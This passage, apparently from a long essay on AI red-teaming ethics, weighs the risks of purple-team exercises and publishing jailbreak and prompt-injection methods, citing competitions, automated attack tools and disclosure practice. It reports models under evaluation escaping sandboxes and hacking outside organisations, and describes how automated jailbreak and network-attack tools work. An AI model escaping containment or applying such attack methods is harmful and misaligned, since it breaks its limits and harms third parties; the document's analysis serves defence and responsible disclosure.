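| SaTML competition | Yes. The chatbots guarded invented secrets | No, although the contestants consented | No. The rules barred repairs during the attack phase, and every defence failed at least once |
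| PAD | Yes. Both sides were versions of one model | Yes. Models wrote the conversations | Partly. The defender trained on the attacks, but many still worked |
| PIPETTE | Yes. The agent used simulated tools | Yes. The tasks were simulations | Partly. The agent trained on the attacks, but some new ones worked |

PAD and PIPETTE come closest to meeting the first two premises, because only software took part in the attacks. The two platforms relied on consent instead of avoiding user data. Consent is a reasonable basis for research, but the data still exist. None of the four projects supports the third premise as it stands. He and colleagues also say that the sandbox conditions end when the developer releases the agent.

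### When isolation fails

In July 2026, two developers disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of real organisations. The first was OpenAI, whose models escaped from a sandbox where the company was evaluating their hacking skills and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI projects, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that they reached Hugging Face's live production systems.

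The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security evaluations. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified the three organisations concerned and Irregular, its partner in the evaluations, on 27 July, and made the incidents public on 30 July. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported that the search covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs.

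Isolation failed in different ways at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" that had accidentally given its Claude models access to the open internet, bne IntelliNews reported. If so, the models had no barrier to break through, although Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that they "broke out" of their test environment. OpenAI's agent got past a barrier through a previously unknown flaw. Checking the settings more carefully might have prevented Anthropic's incidents but not OpenAI's.

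Both companies were running capability evaluations to measure how well a model could hack, not purple-team exercises. Someone who tests whether a support assistant will pay a false refund has much less reason to expect a break-in. The incidents are therefore evidence against only the first premise, and they do not show how often purple-team exercises go wrong.

Even so, some of the circumstances would also arise in purple teaming. The Claude models had kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. Testers may leave out such protections to see what the model itself will do, and the isolation then has to make up for their absence. He et al. also used less restricted models to run their adaptive attacks. They chose public versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed, because an ordinary model often declines to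 write injections.

The breaches were also easy to miss. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed them, and that Anthropic found them only after another company's accident prompted it to look. A purple team that knows of no outside victims may not have checked for any.

Anthropic's evaluations ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, which protected its own users in one respect but failed to protect organisations that had no part in the test. The no-risk argument covers only users of the tested system, so it leaves out these organisations.

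Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a low rate, about one in 47,000, but automated loops make many runs. PIPETTE's attacker trained for 250 steps, with 12 task pairs per step and 6 attempts at each, for a total of 18,000 runs against a single small model. Anthropic's rate doesn't apply to PIPETTE, because PIPETTE's sandbox sends no real email. But a team that connected the same loop to live email or payment tools would have to plan for failures too rare to show up in a short trial.

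A red team should test the complete application, including its live tools, because a simulated payment system may lack the fault that lets a false refund through in the real one. More realistic tests therefore tend to be less isolated. The furniture shop could compromise by giving the red team a few test accounts on the real system, with a low limit on what they can pay out.

Testing from one's own account on a live service does not fully isolate the test either. Tensor Trust, a game about a fictional bank, ran on a commercial OpenAI model. Players found text that often made OpenAI's service return an error partway through an answer, and some used it to stop attacks on their accounts in the game. Toyer and colleagues report no effect on other OpenAI customers, but the text seemed to trigger a fault in the service itself.

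### What the records contain, and who reads them

A platform can record personal information as well as attacks. Tensor Trust stored players' IP addresses and browser versions to fix bugs and prevent abuse, and its service providers could collect information under their own policies. Toyer and colleagues left the IP addresses out of the public data. They published each message's text and time, with a number for the player, so that other researchers can follow how one person's attack developed over several attempts. If a player mentioned their employer in a message, the number would also link that remark to everything else they typed.

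The terms of use asked players not to enter personal information, including real passwords, and the researchers later searched the data for common names and offensive words to remove. These steps reduce the risk, but a search for common names will miss unusual ones. Debenedetti and colleagues state in the SaTML data card that they found nothing sensitive, but they do not describe how they looked. Players also could not consent on behalf of other people they wrote about, such as a neighbour.

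Inside a company, the second premise conflicts with good testing. The furniture shop's blue team tries out its filter on a sample of real messages, which will contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Invented messages would protect customers' privacy but might not resemble what customers write. The shop can limit the intrusion by removing names and addresses before the test and deleting the sample afterwards, but it would still be using customers' data.

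The people who run the tests face a different risk, because they may have to read offensive messages. Some Tensor Trust players swore at the model when they could not get past a strong defence, and the organisers banned a few accounts for repeated and serious violations, such as spreading racial slurs. Software flagged messages that might break the rules, and a team member read some of them to check. To clean the data for publication, the researchers also read messages that matched a list of banned words and looked for more words to add to the list.

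Toyer and colleagues do not report that this work distressed anyone. Their players were trying to rob a fictional bank, so most of the attacks did not need to be offensive. A team that tests how a model responds to talk of suicide or child abuse would read much worse material, and the company that runs the exercise should plan for that as it would for any other hazard at work. A judge model can do much of the reading, as in PAD, but a person still has to check its judgements.

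Protecting staff and players can make the test less complete. Toyer and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may have kept out attacks that depend on forbidden language, but they doubt this affected the quality of the attacks much.

### What a paired defence leaves open

The evidence is weakest for the third premise. When Morasso and colleagues trained models on the attacks they had found and then attacked the models again, the number of working prompts for each harmful request fell by 59 to 92 percent, but an attacker needs only one. On the Qwen model, the attack's success rate fell from between 49 and 91 percent to between 8 and 31 percent, depending on the setting. Users were much safer, but the attacker could still get answers to some requests.

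A defence also protects only the people who receive it. Toyer and colleagues report that in Tensor Trust, a successful attack strategy tended to spread until most active accounts could resist it. Players who had stopped updating their defences presumably stayed exposed as more people learned the attack.

The same could happen to a small firm that installed an assistant two years ago and has nobody to maintain it. Users of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have a similar problem because the developer cannot repair every copy. A purple team may protect the latest version of a model very well while people keep using the old one.

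A defence can also block honest users, like the furniture shop's 150 extra customers a day. Training can have the same effect. Morasso and colleagues found that, before training, IBM's Granite model recognised 146 of 400 attacks and wrongly flagged 8 of 400 harmless prompts (2 percent). After 1,000 training steps, it recognised 397 of the attacks but wrongly flagged 26 of the harmless prompts (6.5 percent). Most developers would happily accept this exchange, but users whose harmless prompts are blocked get nothing in return.

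Defences can have other side effects. Zhou and colleagues mention the risk of data leaks when developers use outside services to filter a model's answers, so a defence may send customers' conversations to another company. They also note that safety standards vary between cultures. A defender that learned one country's idea of an insult could reject ordinary conversation in another and miss real insults there.

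Some defences also make users wait longer. He et al. timed several of them on Qwen3-4B. An agent protected by MELON, which repeats part of the agent's work to look for signs of an injection, took 1.9 to 3.1 times as long as one trained with PIPETTE. PIPETTE changed the average time per task by less than a second, slightly slowing the agent in three of the four groups of tasks and slightly speeding it up in the fourth, banking. Developers can therefore avoid most of the delay, but they have to time the defences to do so.

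### Would users be safer without the tests?

Users face these attacks whether or not anyone tests for them, which is the best reply to the objections above. *Chasing Moving Targets* reports that over a billion people use language models in their daily lives, and stresses that existing safety methods offer them few guarantees. Toyer and colleagues cite 2023 research that turned Bing Chat into a tool for phishing its own users, and other work that found 31 applications vulnerable to prompt injection. Defenders of purple teaming can therefore argue that its risk should be compared with the risk when nobody tests, which is not zero.

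A simple formula separates this reply from the no-risk argument. Let *B* be the harm that the repairs prevent. Let *T* be the expected harm from running the tests, *F* the expected harm from findings that reach attackers, and *D* the harm that the changed defence does to honest users. The change in total harm is

Δ = *T* + *F* + *D* − *B*

The no-risk argument holds only if *T*, *F* and *D* are all zero, while the reply requires only a negative Δ, which is much easier to achieve. Many exercises probably achieve it, given how much training can reduce the success of attacks, but no project described so far has measured all four quantities.

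An exercise that reduces total harm can still leave some users worse off. Suppose, with invented figures, that two bakeries use the same assistant and that attackers extract 20 customers' addresses a year from each. The first bakery holds a purple-team exercise and reduces its losses to 8. One of the attacks leaks, and the second bakery, which has not installed the fix, now loses 25. The combined loss falls from 40 addresses to 33, but the second bakery's customers are worse off than they would have been without the exercise.

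Testing leaves some outsiders worse off than no testing would. The organisations that the Claude models broke into may well have had other attackers to worry about, but these break-ins would not have happened if Anthropic had not run its evaluations. The organisations could accept that such evaluations are worthwhile in general and still object to being harmed by them.

The reply is also less convincing for attacks that only the red team knows than for attacks that criminals already use. PIPETTE rewards its attacker for finding strategies that the attacker has not used before, so some of its successful attacks may be new to everyone. Until the developer has repaired the agent, a stolen copy of these attacks could be more useful to a criminal than anything on a jailbreak website.

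Besides, a developer usually has more options than testing or not testing. It can also test in a tighter sandbox, use invented data or keep the findings private for longer. The risk of a test should therefore be compared with the risk of the safest way to get the same information. If the furniture shop could learn the same thing from a simulated payment system, the existence of fraudsters would not justify testing on the live one.

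### A narrower claim

The no-risk claim is very nearly true of running the tests, provided the model works on simulated tasks with invented data and cannot reach anything outside the test environment. PAD and PIPETTE come close to this. The testers have to check that the isolation holds, for example by trying to get out themselves, and someone should watch for outside connections during the tests instead of finding them in the records later. If the exercise involves live tools, real messages or a service that other people use, the testers can still keep the risk small, but they cannot claim that there is none.

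Changing the defence nearly always carries some risk to honest users, because filters and trained models make mistakes. But a developer can measure much of this harm in advance by running the changed system on ordinary tasks. The loss can be small. In tests by He and colleagues, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed rose slightly on two models after PIPETTE's training and fell by about one percentage point on the other two. The developer of a hosted service can also restore the old version if customers start complaining, though this brings back the old weakness.

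No one can give a general assurance that releasing the findings is safe. Debenedetti and colleagues have a reasonable case for calling their risks limited, because many of the attacks they published were designed to extract a six-character secret. Other results of purple teaming have wider uses. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* presents the attacker from its training as a general-purpose tool that people can use directly against other models, and the code is public. A blue team could use that code to test its own assistant, but a criminal could also use it to train an attacker against someone else's. A developer can quickly switch off a bad filter but cannot recall an attack that other people have copied.

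## Can dual use justify publishing attack methods?

Researchers who publish an attack often describe it as dual use, meaning that it can serve both defence and harm. The description is usually true, but it does not settle whether they should publish, because it leaves open whether the benefit outweighs the harm. For example, the furniture shop's red team wrote 18 attacks that got past the new filter. The blue team could use that list to improve the filter, and a fraudster could use it to get refunds.

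Justifying publication requires weighing its marginal benefit, the harm that only publication would prevent, against its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what attackers could already do. Publication also has to be better than other ways of sharing the attack. If the shop can get the same repair by sending its list privately to the filter's developer, the repair doesn't justify posting the list publicly.

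Dual use does not rule out publication. Almost any useful security advice could help an attacker, including a manual on testing for weaknesses, but defenders would be much worse off without such advice.

### What publication can achieve

Defenders cannot repair a weakness they do not know about. A private report informs only the developer who receives it, but other products may have the same weakness, and the researchers may not know those products exist. One attack from the Tensor Trust game worked on chatbots from three companies. A public description can reach all the affected developers and their customers. The furniture shop cannot retrain another company's model, but once it knows about an attack, it can require an employee to approve refunds until the developer fixes the weakness.

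Secrecy protects users only until attackers discover a weakness. After that, it leaves most defenders unaware of a weakness that attackers know about. Developers may also ignore a private report, but a paper that customers and journalists can read is harder to ignore.

Publication also lets other people check a claim. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 automated attacks with the same attacking model and method but different instructions about what to look for. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31). They conclude that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing the instructions behind it. They also reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, and found that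 some researchers had withheld their instructions to prevent misuse. In such cases, they recommend at least describing the instructions, such as their length and whether they included examples.

The most ambitious argument is that studying attacks leads to better defences in general. In *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0*, a vision statement for the US National Science Foundation, McDaniel and Koushanfar (2023) call for attack research to receive as much funding as defence research. They cite kCTF, a Google programme that pays up to $133,337 for breaking into a copy of the company's set-up. Google pays even when the flaw is already public, because it wants to learn the technique and build defences that stop every attack of that type.

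The programme is good evidence that attack research helps defenders, but weaker evidence that the results should be published. McDaniel and Koushanfar say that Google improves its defences by studying the exploits participants submit. It could do this without anyone else reading them. They also say that proposals for attack research should include a plan for assessing risks, and that researchers must disclose flaws responsibly.

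Restricting knowledge of attacks can hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face found that leading commercial models refused to help with critical defensive work, so it switched to open-weight models, according to *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026).

### What attackers gain

An attacker who would never have found a weakness can copy the attack from a paper. As the competitions and training experiments showed, copying an attack is usually faster than building a defence, and the defence may be incomplete. The attack may also work on other models, including open-weight copies that their developer cannot repair.

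For these reasons, language models differ from ordinary software, where publication has a better record. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that people debating whether to publish AI research have borrowed their conclusions from an older debate about software flaws. They write that disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but that nobody can assume the same of AI research. Which side benefits more depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the knowledge anyway.

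Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before chatbots came into wide use, but language models are difficult to repair, which supports their caution. They warn only against assuming that publication helps defenders, and do not show that it helps attackers more.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses a broader term for this danger, "information hazard", which he defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He observes that people commonly favour spreading knowledge by default, and that these hazards are easy to overlook because they are often subtler than physical threats.

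The term "information hazard" has the same limitation as "dual use", because almost any fact about a weakness could help someone do harm. Bostrom's categories are more helpful. According to *Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a *data hazard* comes from specific data, which could include the exact text of a working jailbreak. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without details. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something already known. A researcher who describes a new jailbreak but withholds its text avoids the data hazard but not the other two.

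Withholding the details also gives less protection when software can work them out. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for recent papers on jailbreaking, selects promising attacks and writes code to carry them out. It also combines ideas from several papers into new attacks, and it revises any attack that succeeds on fewer than 30 percent of the test cases. Against one Llama model, the program's proposed attacks succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a collection of attacks that people had developed. Leaving the code out of a paper may therefore delay a capable attacker only briefly. Defenders can use the same program to test their own models soon after a paper describes a new attack.

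### Measuring what a published attack adds

Saebo and colleagues directly measured one kind of marginal risk, using known flaws in ordinary software. Security researchers often publish a *proof of concept*, a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real, such as an input that crashes a program. An *exploit* goes further and achieves something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine. Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to write exploits, with and without a working proof of concept.

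Some proofs of concept give an attacker much more than others. The table shows how many exploits succeeded for the two most powerful kinds.

| Model | What the proof of concept provides | Successes without it | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | A strong attack technique, but not a finished attack | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | A finished or nearly finished attack | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
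| MiMo V2.6 Pro | A strong attack technique, but not a finished attack | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | A finished or nearly finished attack | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The difference between the last two columns is what publication would add. DeepSeek exploited 11 more flaws when it had a finished or nearly finished attack to copy. MiMo exploited only 5 more, because it could already exploit 21 of the 27 without help. Keeping such a proof of concept secret therefore achieves less against an attacker with a better model. But the success counts understate the help, because both models also needed far fewer tokens when they had a proof of concept of either kind, which makes an attack cheaper. Neither model produced a working exploit for nine flaws, even with a proof of concept, because it did little more than trigger the bug.

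The samples are small and the numbers do not apply to jailbreaks, but the same comparison would work for a new jailbreak method. Researchers could give one group of attackers the paper and another group only what was already public.

### Five ethics statements

None of the ethics statements in five recent papers reports such a comparison. Three of the papers examine attacks on language models. They are *AutoRedTeamer*, the study by Feffer and colleagues, and *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), which presents a program that attacks chatbots over many turns of conversation. The other two use language models to attack computer networks. *PentestChain* (Patel and Almaiah, 2026) automates security tests with free models, and *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) automates attacks that spread from one machine to another.

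| Paper | Main argument for going ahead | What the public gets | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoRedTeamer* | Testing leads to stronger defences | A detailed description and the code for one attack | The researchers reported the flaws to the models' providers before publication |
| *AMT-X* | The techniques are already known | A working version of the program | The researchers withheld transcripts and separate attack texts |
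| *PentestChain* | It combines public tools and contains no new exploits | The source code | Safety controls are on by default |
| *Incalmo* | Similar tools have helped defenders more than attackers | All the code and the test networks | The researchers informed leading model providers |
| Feffer and colleagues | The attack method and original instructions were already public | The findings and the instructions | The researchers withheld the raw attacks, except on request, and promised to notify the models' developers before any release |

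Feffer and colleagues come closest to identifying the marginal risk of publishing their work. They argue that an attacker gains only their general finding about how to write instructions, because everything else was already available. That finding could help an attacker a little. For instance, instructions that included examples tended to produce more successful attacks. The argument is plausible, but they do not measure how much the finding helps.

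Singer and colleagues argue that dual-use tools, such as programs that search for bugs, have helped defenders more than attackers, and they "believe the same will be true" of autonomous red teams. They also consider the effects on several groups, including companies, model providers and society, and conclude that the benefits outweigh the potential harms, but they give no figures for either.

The comparison with bug-finding programs is also incomplete. When such a program finds a bug in widely used software, the developer can fix it once for every customer. Incalmo finds weaknesses in one company's network, such as passwords stored as plain text, so each company has to run the tool and fix its own network. A company that has never heard of Incalmo gets no direct benefit, but attackers can still use the tool against it.

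The paper also argues that real attackers already use language models, so defenders should benefit from them too. But its tool, Incalmo, obtained important data or machines in 37 of 40 test networks, compared with 3 of 40 for the best earlier system based on language models, and a successful attack cost no more than $15. Researchers who report such an advance cannot also assume that attackers will gain little from it. A real attack would be harder because the test networks had no defenders, but the older systems also faced no defenders.

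Shen and colleagues avoid this contradiction because they do not claim that AMT-X works better than earlier attacks. They tested it on six models with seven harmful goals, and it got at least a partly usable answer in 97.6 to 100 percent of cases. They regard this as "measurement of a known risk" that does not require coordinated disclosure to the models' developers. They did report the specific flaws they found in live services during earlier work, and made sure these were fixed before publication.

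However, combining known techniques can make an attack more effective. AMT-X succeeded in at most 36 percent of the 42 cases when Shen and colleagues limited it to the early stages of its conversation, but in 97.6 percent when they included the later stages. The program that organises these stages is public, so anyone can presumably run it to produce new transcripts, and withholding the existing ones protects less than it seems to. The paper also offers no training data or tested defence to offset this risk, whereas its own comparison lists two earlier attack projects as having made a defensive contribution.

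Even if the risk is known, the developers have good reason to want the details, and telling them privately would add almost no danger. Zhou, Wu and colleagues reported every flaw they found to the models' providers before publication. But reporting a flaw does not guarantee that it will be fixed, and they do not say in their ethics statement whether the providers fixed anything. They also warn that increasingly advanced attack tools could outpace defences.

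Notifying model providers is most useful when attackers depend on those providers. Singer and colleagues could not test some of OpenAI's models because a safeguard in its public service blocked the attacks. They got meaningful results only with models hosted by their developers, who can monitor use. A year later, the three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested rarely refused risky requests and had the highest success rates of the ten models in the study. The two studies used different tasks, but an attacker who can use such a model does not have to get past a provider's safeguards.

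### Old exploits and new users

The claim that a tool contains no new exploits needs more scrutiny, because such a tool can still add risk. Patel and Almaiah say that PentestChain only automates existing, publicly documented tools, but concede that its added risk "is one of accessibility and scale".

This could be a substantial risk. PentestChain can run a small language model on the user's own computer, and a complete test took about 22 minutes on average with no charge for a commercial model. The paper cites earlier research in which an agent based on GPT-4 cost $3.52 per run. At that price, attacking 10,000 machines would cost $35,200, which would deter many criminals. Patel and Almaiah present the saving as a benefit for small organisations that cannot afford regular security tests, but it also benefits attackers with little money.

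PentestChain's four safety controls do little to prevent criminal use. They include a log of the tool's actions and a list of the addresses it may attack. The list can stop an outsider from using somebody else's copy to attack a third party. But a criminal who installs the tool decides what goes on the list, and anyone can change the controls in published source code.

The test results suggest that PentestChain mainly threatens systems that nobody has updated. Four of the five targets were old and deliberately vulnerable. The tool failed to break into the fifth, a modern Linux server with mostly up-to-date software, although the researchers tried only once. Systems that nobody updates also stay exposed longest after a flaw becomes public.

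A tool can also make an old exploit more dangerous by bringing it to the attention of people who had overlooked it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Experts learn no new way to break in from a tool without new exploits, but it may still let more people use the old ways, more easily and against more targets.

### Counting attacker-months

A simple model with invented figures shows how these considerations interact. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used assistant. Over the next 12 months, 20 attackers would discover it independently at an even rate. Publishing it would immediately bring the total number of attackers to 200. The developer would release a fix one month after a private report.

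The cost of each choice, in *attacker-months*, is the number of attackers who know the flaw, multiplied by the number of months and by the share of deployments (installed copies) that are still exposed:

cost = attackers × months × share exposed

If the researcher stays silent and nobody fixes the flaw, the number of attackers rises from 0 to 20 and averages 10. The harm is then 10 × 12 × 1 = 120.

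Suppose instead that the researcher reports the flaw and publishes it at the end of month three. The number of attackers rises from 0 to about 1.67 in the first month, averaging 0.83. If every deployment then gets the fix, the later publication adds nothing and the total is 0.83 × 1 × 1, or about 0.8.

The result changes completely if 10 percent of deployments never get the fix:

| Period | Average number of attackers | Months | Share exposed | Attacker-months |
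|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Months 2 and 3 | 3.33 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Months 4 to 12 | 200 | 9 | 0.1 | 180 |
| Total | | | | 181.5 |

If the researcher reports the flaw but never publishes it, the first month still adds 0.83 to the total. Over the other 11 months, the number of attackers rises from 1.67 to 20, averaging 10.83, and they can attack only 10 percent of deployments. These months add 10.83 × 11 × 0.1, or about 11.9, bringing the total to about 13.

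The next table adds the option of publishing at once without a private report. The assumption is still that the developer needs a month to release a fix.

| Choice | If every deployment gets the fix | If 10% never get it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent (no fix in either case) | 120 | 120 |
| Publish at once | 200 | 420 |
| Report, then publish at the end of month three | 0.8 | 182 |
| Report and never publish | 0.8 | 13 |

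Reporting an attack privately and then publishing it is better than doing neither only if fewer than about 6.6 percent of deployments remain exposed. It is never better than reporting privately without publishing, because the model includes no benefit from publication itself.

Publishing the attack could help defenders if it persuaded more customers to install the fix. But to do no more harm than reporting alone, publication would have to immediately cut the share of customers exposed from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent.

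The case for publication is stronger if the developer ignores the private report. Suppose publication at the end of month three forces the developer to release a fix a month later, and every deployment gets it. The harm is 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 over the first three months and 200 in the fourth, for a total of 207.5. This is still worse than a year of silence, but two years of silence would bring the harm to 480, because attackers would keep discovering the flaw at the same rate. If 10 percent of deployments stayed exposed, though, the total harm with publication would be about 608 over the two years, which is again worse than silence.

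Both of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors affect the result in this model. If no defence is possible, publishing at the end of month three gives a total of 7.5 + 200 × 9, or about 1,808 attacker-months. If attackers would discover the flaw anyway, publication matters much less. For example, if 190 of the 200 attackers already know about it by month three and 10 percent of deployments are exposed, publication adds only 10 × 9 × 0.1 = 9 attacker-months.

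But the model should count the attackers who can use the flaw, not everyone who has heard of it. If all 200 attackers know about the flaw but only 20 have the skill to exploit it, a free tool that enables the other 180 adds 180 × 9 × 0.1 = 162 attacker-months. A tool that contains no new exploits can therefore still add attacker-months by letting more people use the old ones.

### What the model leaves out

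The model treats all attackers and deployments as equal, but one skilled attacker may do more harm than 100 beginners, and an exposed hospital deployment matters more than an exposed poetry generator. It also treats a fix as complete, although training a language model against attacks usually leaves some of them working. If an attack still worked half the time after the fix, every deployment would remain partly exposed, and publication would look worse than it does in the table.

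Other things the model leaves out favour publication. Attackers may share or sell a secret flaw, so the number who know about it could rise much faster than in the model. Customers who read about a flaw can protect themselves before the developer has a fix, for example by switching off a tool. Publication also reaches developers of similar products who never received the private report. Some published results turn out to be wrong, and other researchers can discover this only if they have enough detail to repeat the attack.

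The most important omission is the general defences that publication can inspire. In the example with 10 percent of deployments exposed, publishing adds about 169 attacker-months compared with reporting alone. Suppose the published attack leads to a defence that also prevents two other flaws, each of which would have added 120 attacker-months. The defence then prevents 240 attacker-months, more than publication added. Researchers can seldom predict whether an attack will inspire such a defence, but they can more easily find out how many deployments still lack the fix by asking the developer before they publish.

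## What should be disclosed, to whom and when?

The furniture shop's red team has 18 attacks that get past the new filter. Besides hiding them or posting them online, it could send them to the filter's developer, publish only the success rate, or publish the attacks after the filter is repaired. These options differ in who can use the attacks and who can check that they work.

### Six forms of release

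| Form of release | What defenders can do with it | What attackers gain | Can others check the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report only | The developer who receives it can repair the weakness | Nothing, unless the report leaks | Only the developer can |
| Report, then publication | The developer can repair first, and everyone else can act later | An attack on copies without the repair | Yes, if they can still test an unrepaired version |
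| Aggregate results only | Buyers can compare products | A hint about which products are weakest | Only by running tests of their own |
| Data on request | Approved people can test and train with the attacks | Little, if somebody checks the applicants | Approved people can |
| Defence without the attack | Users get protection | A hint about what the defence blocks | Only with attacks of their own |
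| Full code and data | Anyone can test, train and build on the attacks | A working attack | Yes |

Reporting attacks privately works well when the developer wants help. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the security nonprofit FAR.AI, describes joint work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its safety filters. FAR.AI found attacks, reported them and helped fix the vulnerabilities. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' own account of how well the fixes work.

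Aggregate results help buyers more than developers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* presents FAR.AI's security leaderboard as the first systematic comparison of the safeguards against misuse that leading developers ship. A developer embarrassed by a low score may improve its safeguards, but the score does not show which attack they failed to stop. A criminal can also use the ranking to decide which model to try first.

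Feffer and colleagues share their raw attacks on request, so someone has to decide who gets them. Strict checks keep out fraudsters but may also exclude a furniture shop's only engineer, who has no university email address.

Releasing a defence without the attack still gives attackers some information. Anthropic points out that people can sometimes build an exploit for ordinary software from a security patch. Attackers cannot read the filter on a hosted model, but they can learn about it from how it reacts, as the SaTML contestants did.

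Full release gives other researchers the most to work with. Because the Tensor Trust data are public, a later group could find the benchmark case with the incomplete access code, which nobody outside the project could have found from an average score.

Researchers can combine these forms. The furniture shop could send the 18 attacks to the filter's developer today and publish the 9 percent success rate next month, without posting the attacks.

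### How it works for ordinary software

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the company that can fix it. The two agree on an embargo, a period in which the researcher doesn't discuss the flaw publicly. The company writes a patch, customers install it, and the researcher then publishes the finding and gets the credit.

If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator can pass the report on to them. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988 it has accepted reports, coordinated fixes with the affected companies and then published advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) stress in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that under this system no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. The embargo on publication traditionally lasted a few months, during which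 researchers could privately tell other affected companies.

The procedure relies on someone owning the faulty code, a patch that removes the fault, and both sides agreeing that the fault is gone. All three are harder to achieve with a language model.

### One jailbreak, many developers

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, discovered in September 2025 that a tool he had built for safety research could easily become a *universal jailbreak*, one that works for many kinds of harmful request. The jailbreak also worked on models from several companies, so he tried to inform all of them.

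In October he wrote to the address that SpaceXAI (then called xAI) gives for reporting problems with its models. He included screenshots of very harmful answers, including a redacted guide to making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI's later models resisted the jailbreak much better, but he does not know whether his report contributed. Some developers fixed the weakness, while others kept releasing models that had it.

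Barton-Cooper later tested the jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 harmful requests. It worked for 84 to 100 percent of the requests on the nine most vulnerable models, but for none on several newer ones. No single publication date suits models that differ this much. Publishing once the first developer has a fix would expose the other developers' users, while waiting for the last fix would let the slowest company delay publication indefinitely. He decided to publish the success rates and a general description, and to share the full prompt only with affected developers and government AI safety institutes.

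Other researchers have had similar trouble. Futurism reports that Fire and Rokach warned leading developers about another universal jailbreak and found the responses "underwhelming". Some developers did not answer, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These cases do not show how often developers ignore reports, since researchers whose reports led to a quick repair have less reason to complain in public.

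Developers can be hard to reach even when they are willing to receive reports. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accept anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's form for security flaws has 7 fields, while the one from MITRE, an American research organisation, has 53. Most forms identify the system only by the model's name, but developers also need to know the version and whether the reporter used it through a website, an API or another company's product.

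Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their group had earlier called for legal protection for researchers who test AI in good faith, and for coordinated disclosure of safety problems as well as security flaws. They tried out these ideas with hundreds of red teamers at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

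FLARE-AI, the group's reporting tool, replaces the separate forms with a single form that has six required fields. The software suggests recipients, and the reporter chooses among them. Longpre and colleagues developed the tool with advice from 49 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When it launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. Barton-Cooper would have had less to type if he had used it, but SpaceXAI could still have ignored his report.

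Sending a report to more organisations also makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients has a 1 percent chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent. For a dangerous attack, the first message could therefore describe just the type of weakness, and the full text could go only to recipients who confirm that their model is affected.

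### Bounties that buy silence

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and then sign a non-disclosure agreement. The developer grades each submission against criteria the researcher cannot see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google instead relies on feedback buttons in its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that these give users nowhere to describe how they obtained a harmful answer.

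Anthropic's NDA covers jailbreaks even after the company has fixed them, and OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". If a researcher submits a jailbreak to OpenAI and then discovers that it also works on a Google model, it is unclear whether the researcher may tell Google.

Some secrecy is reasonable because a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent could do terrible harm before anyone fixes the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let an NDA cover the full prompts and the harmful answers, but they would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

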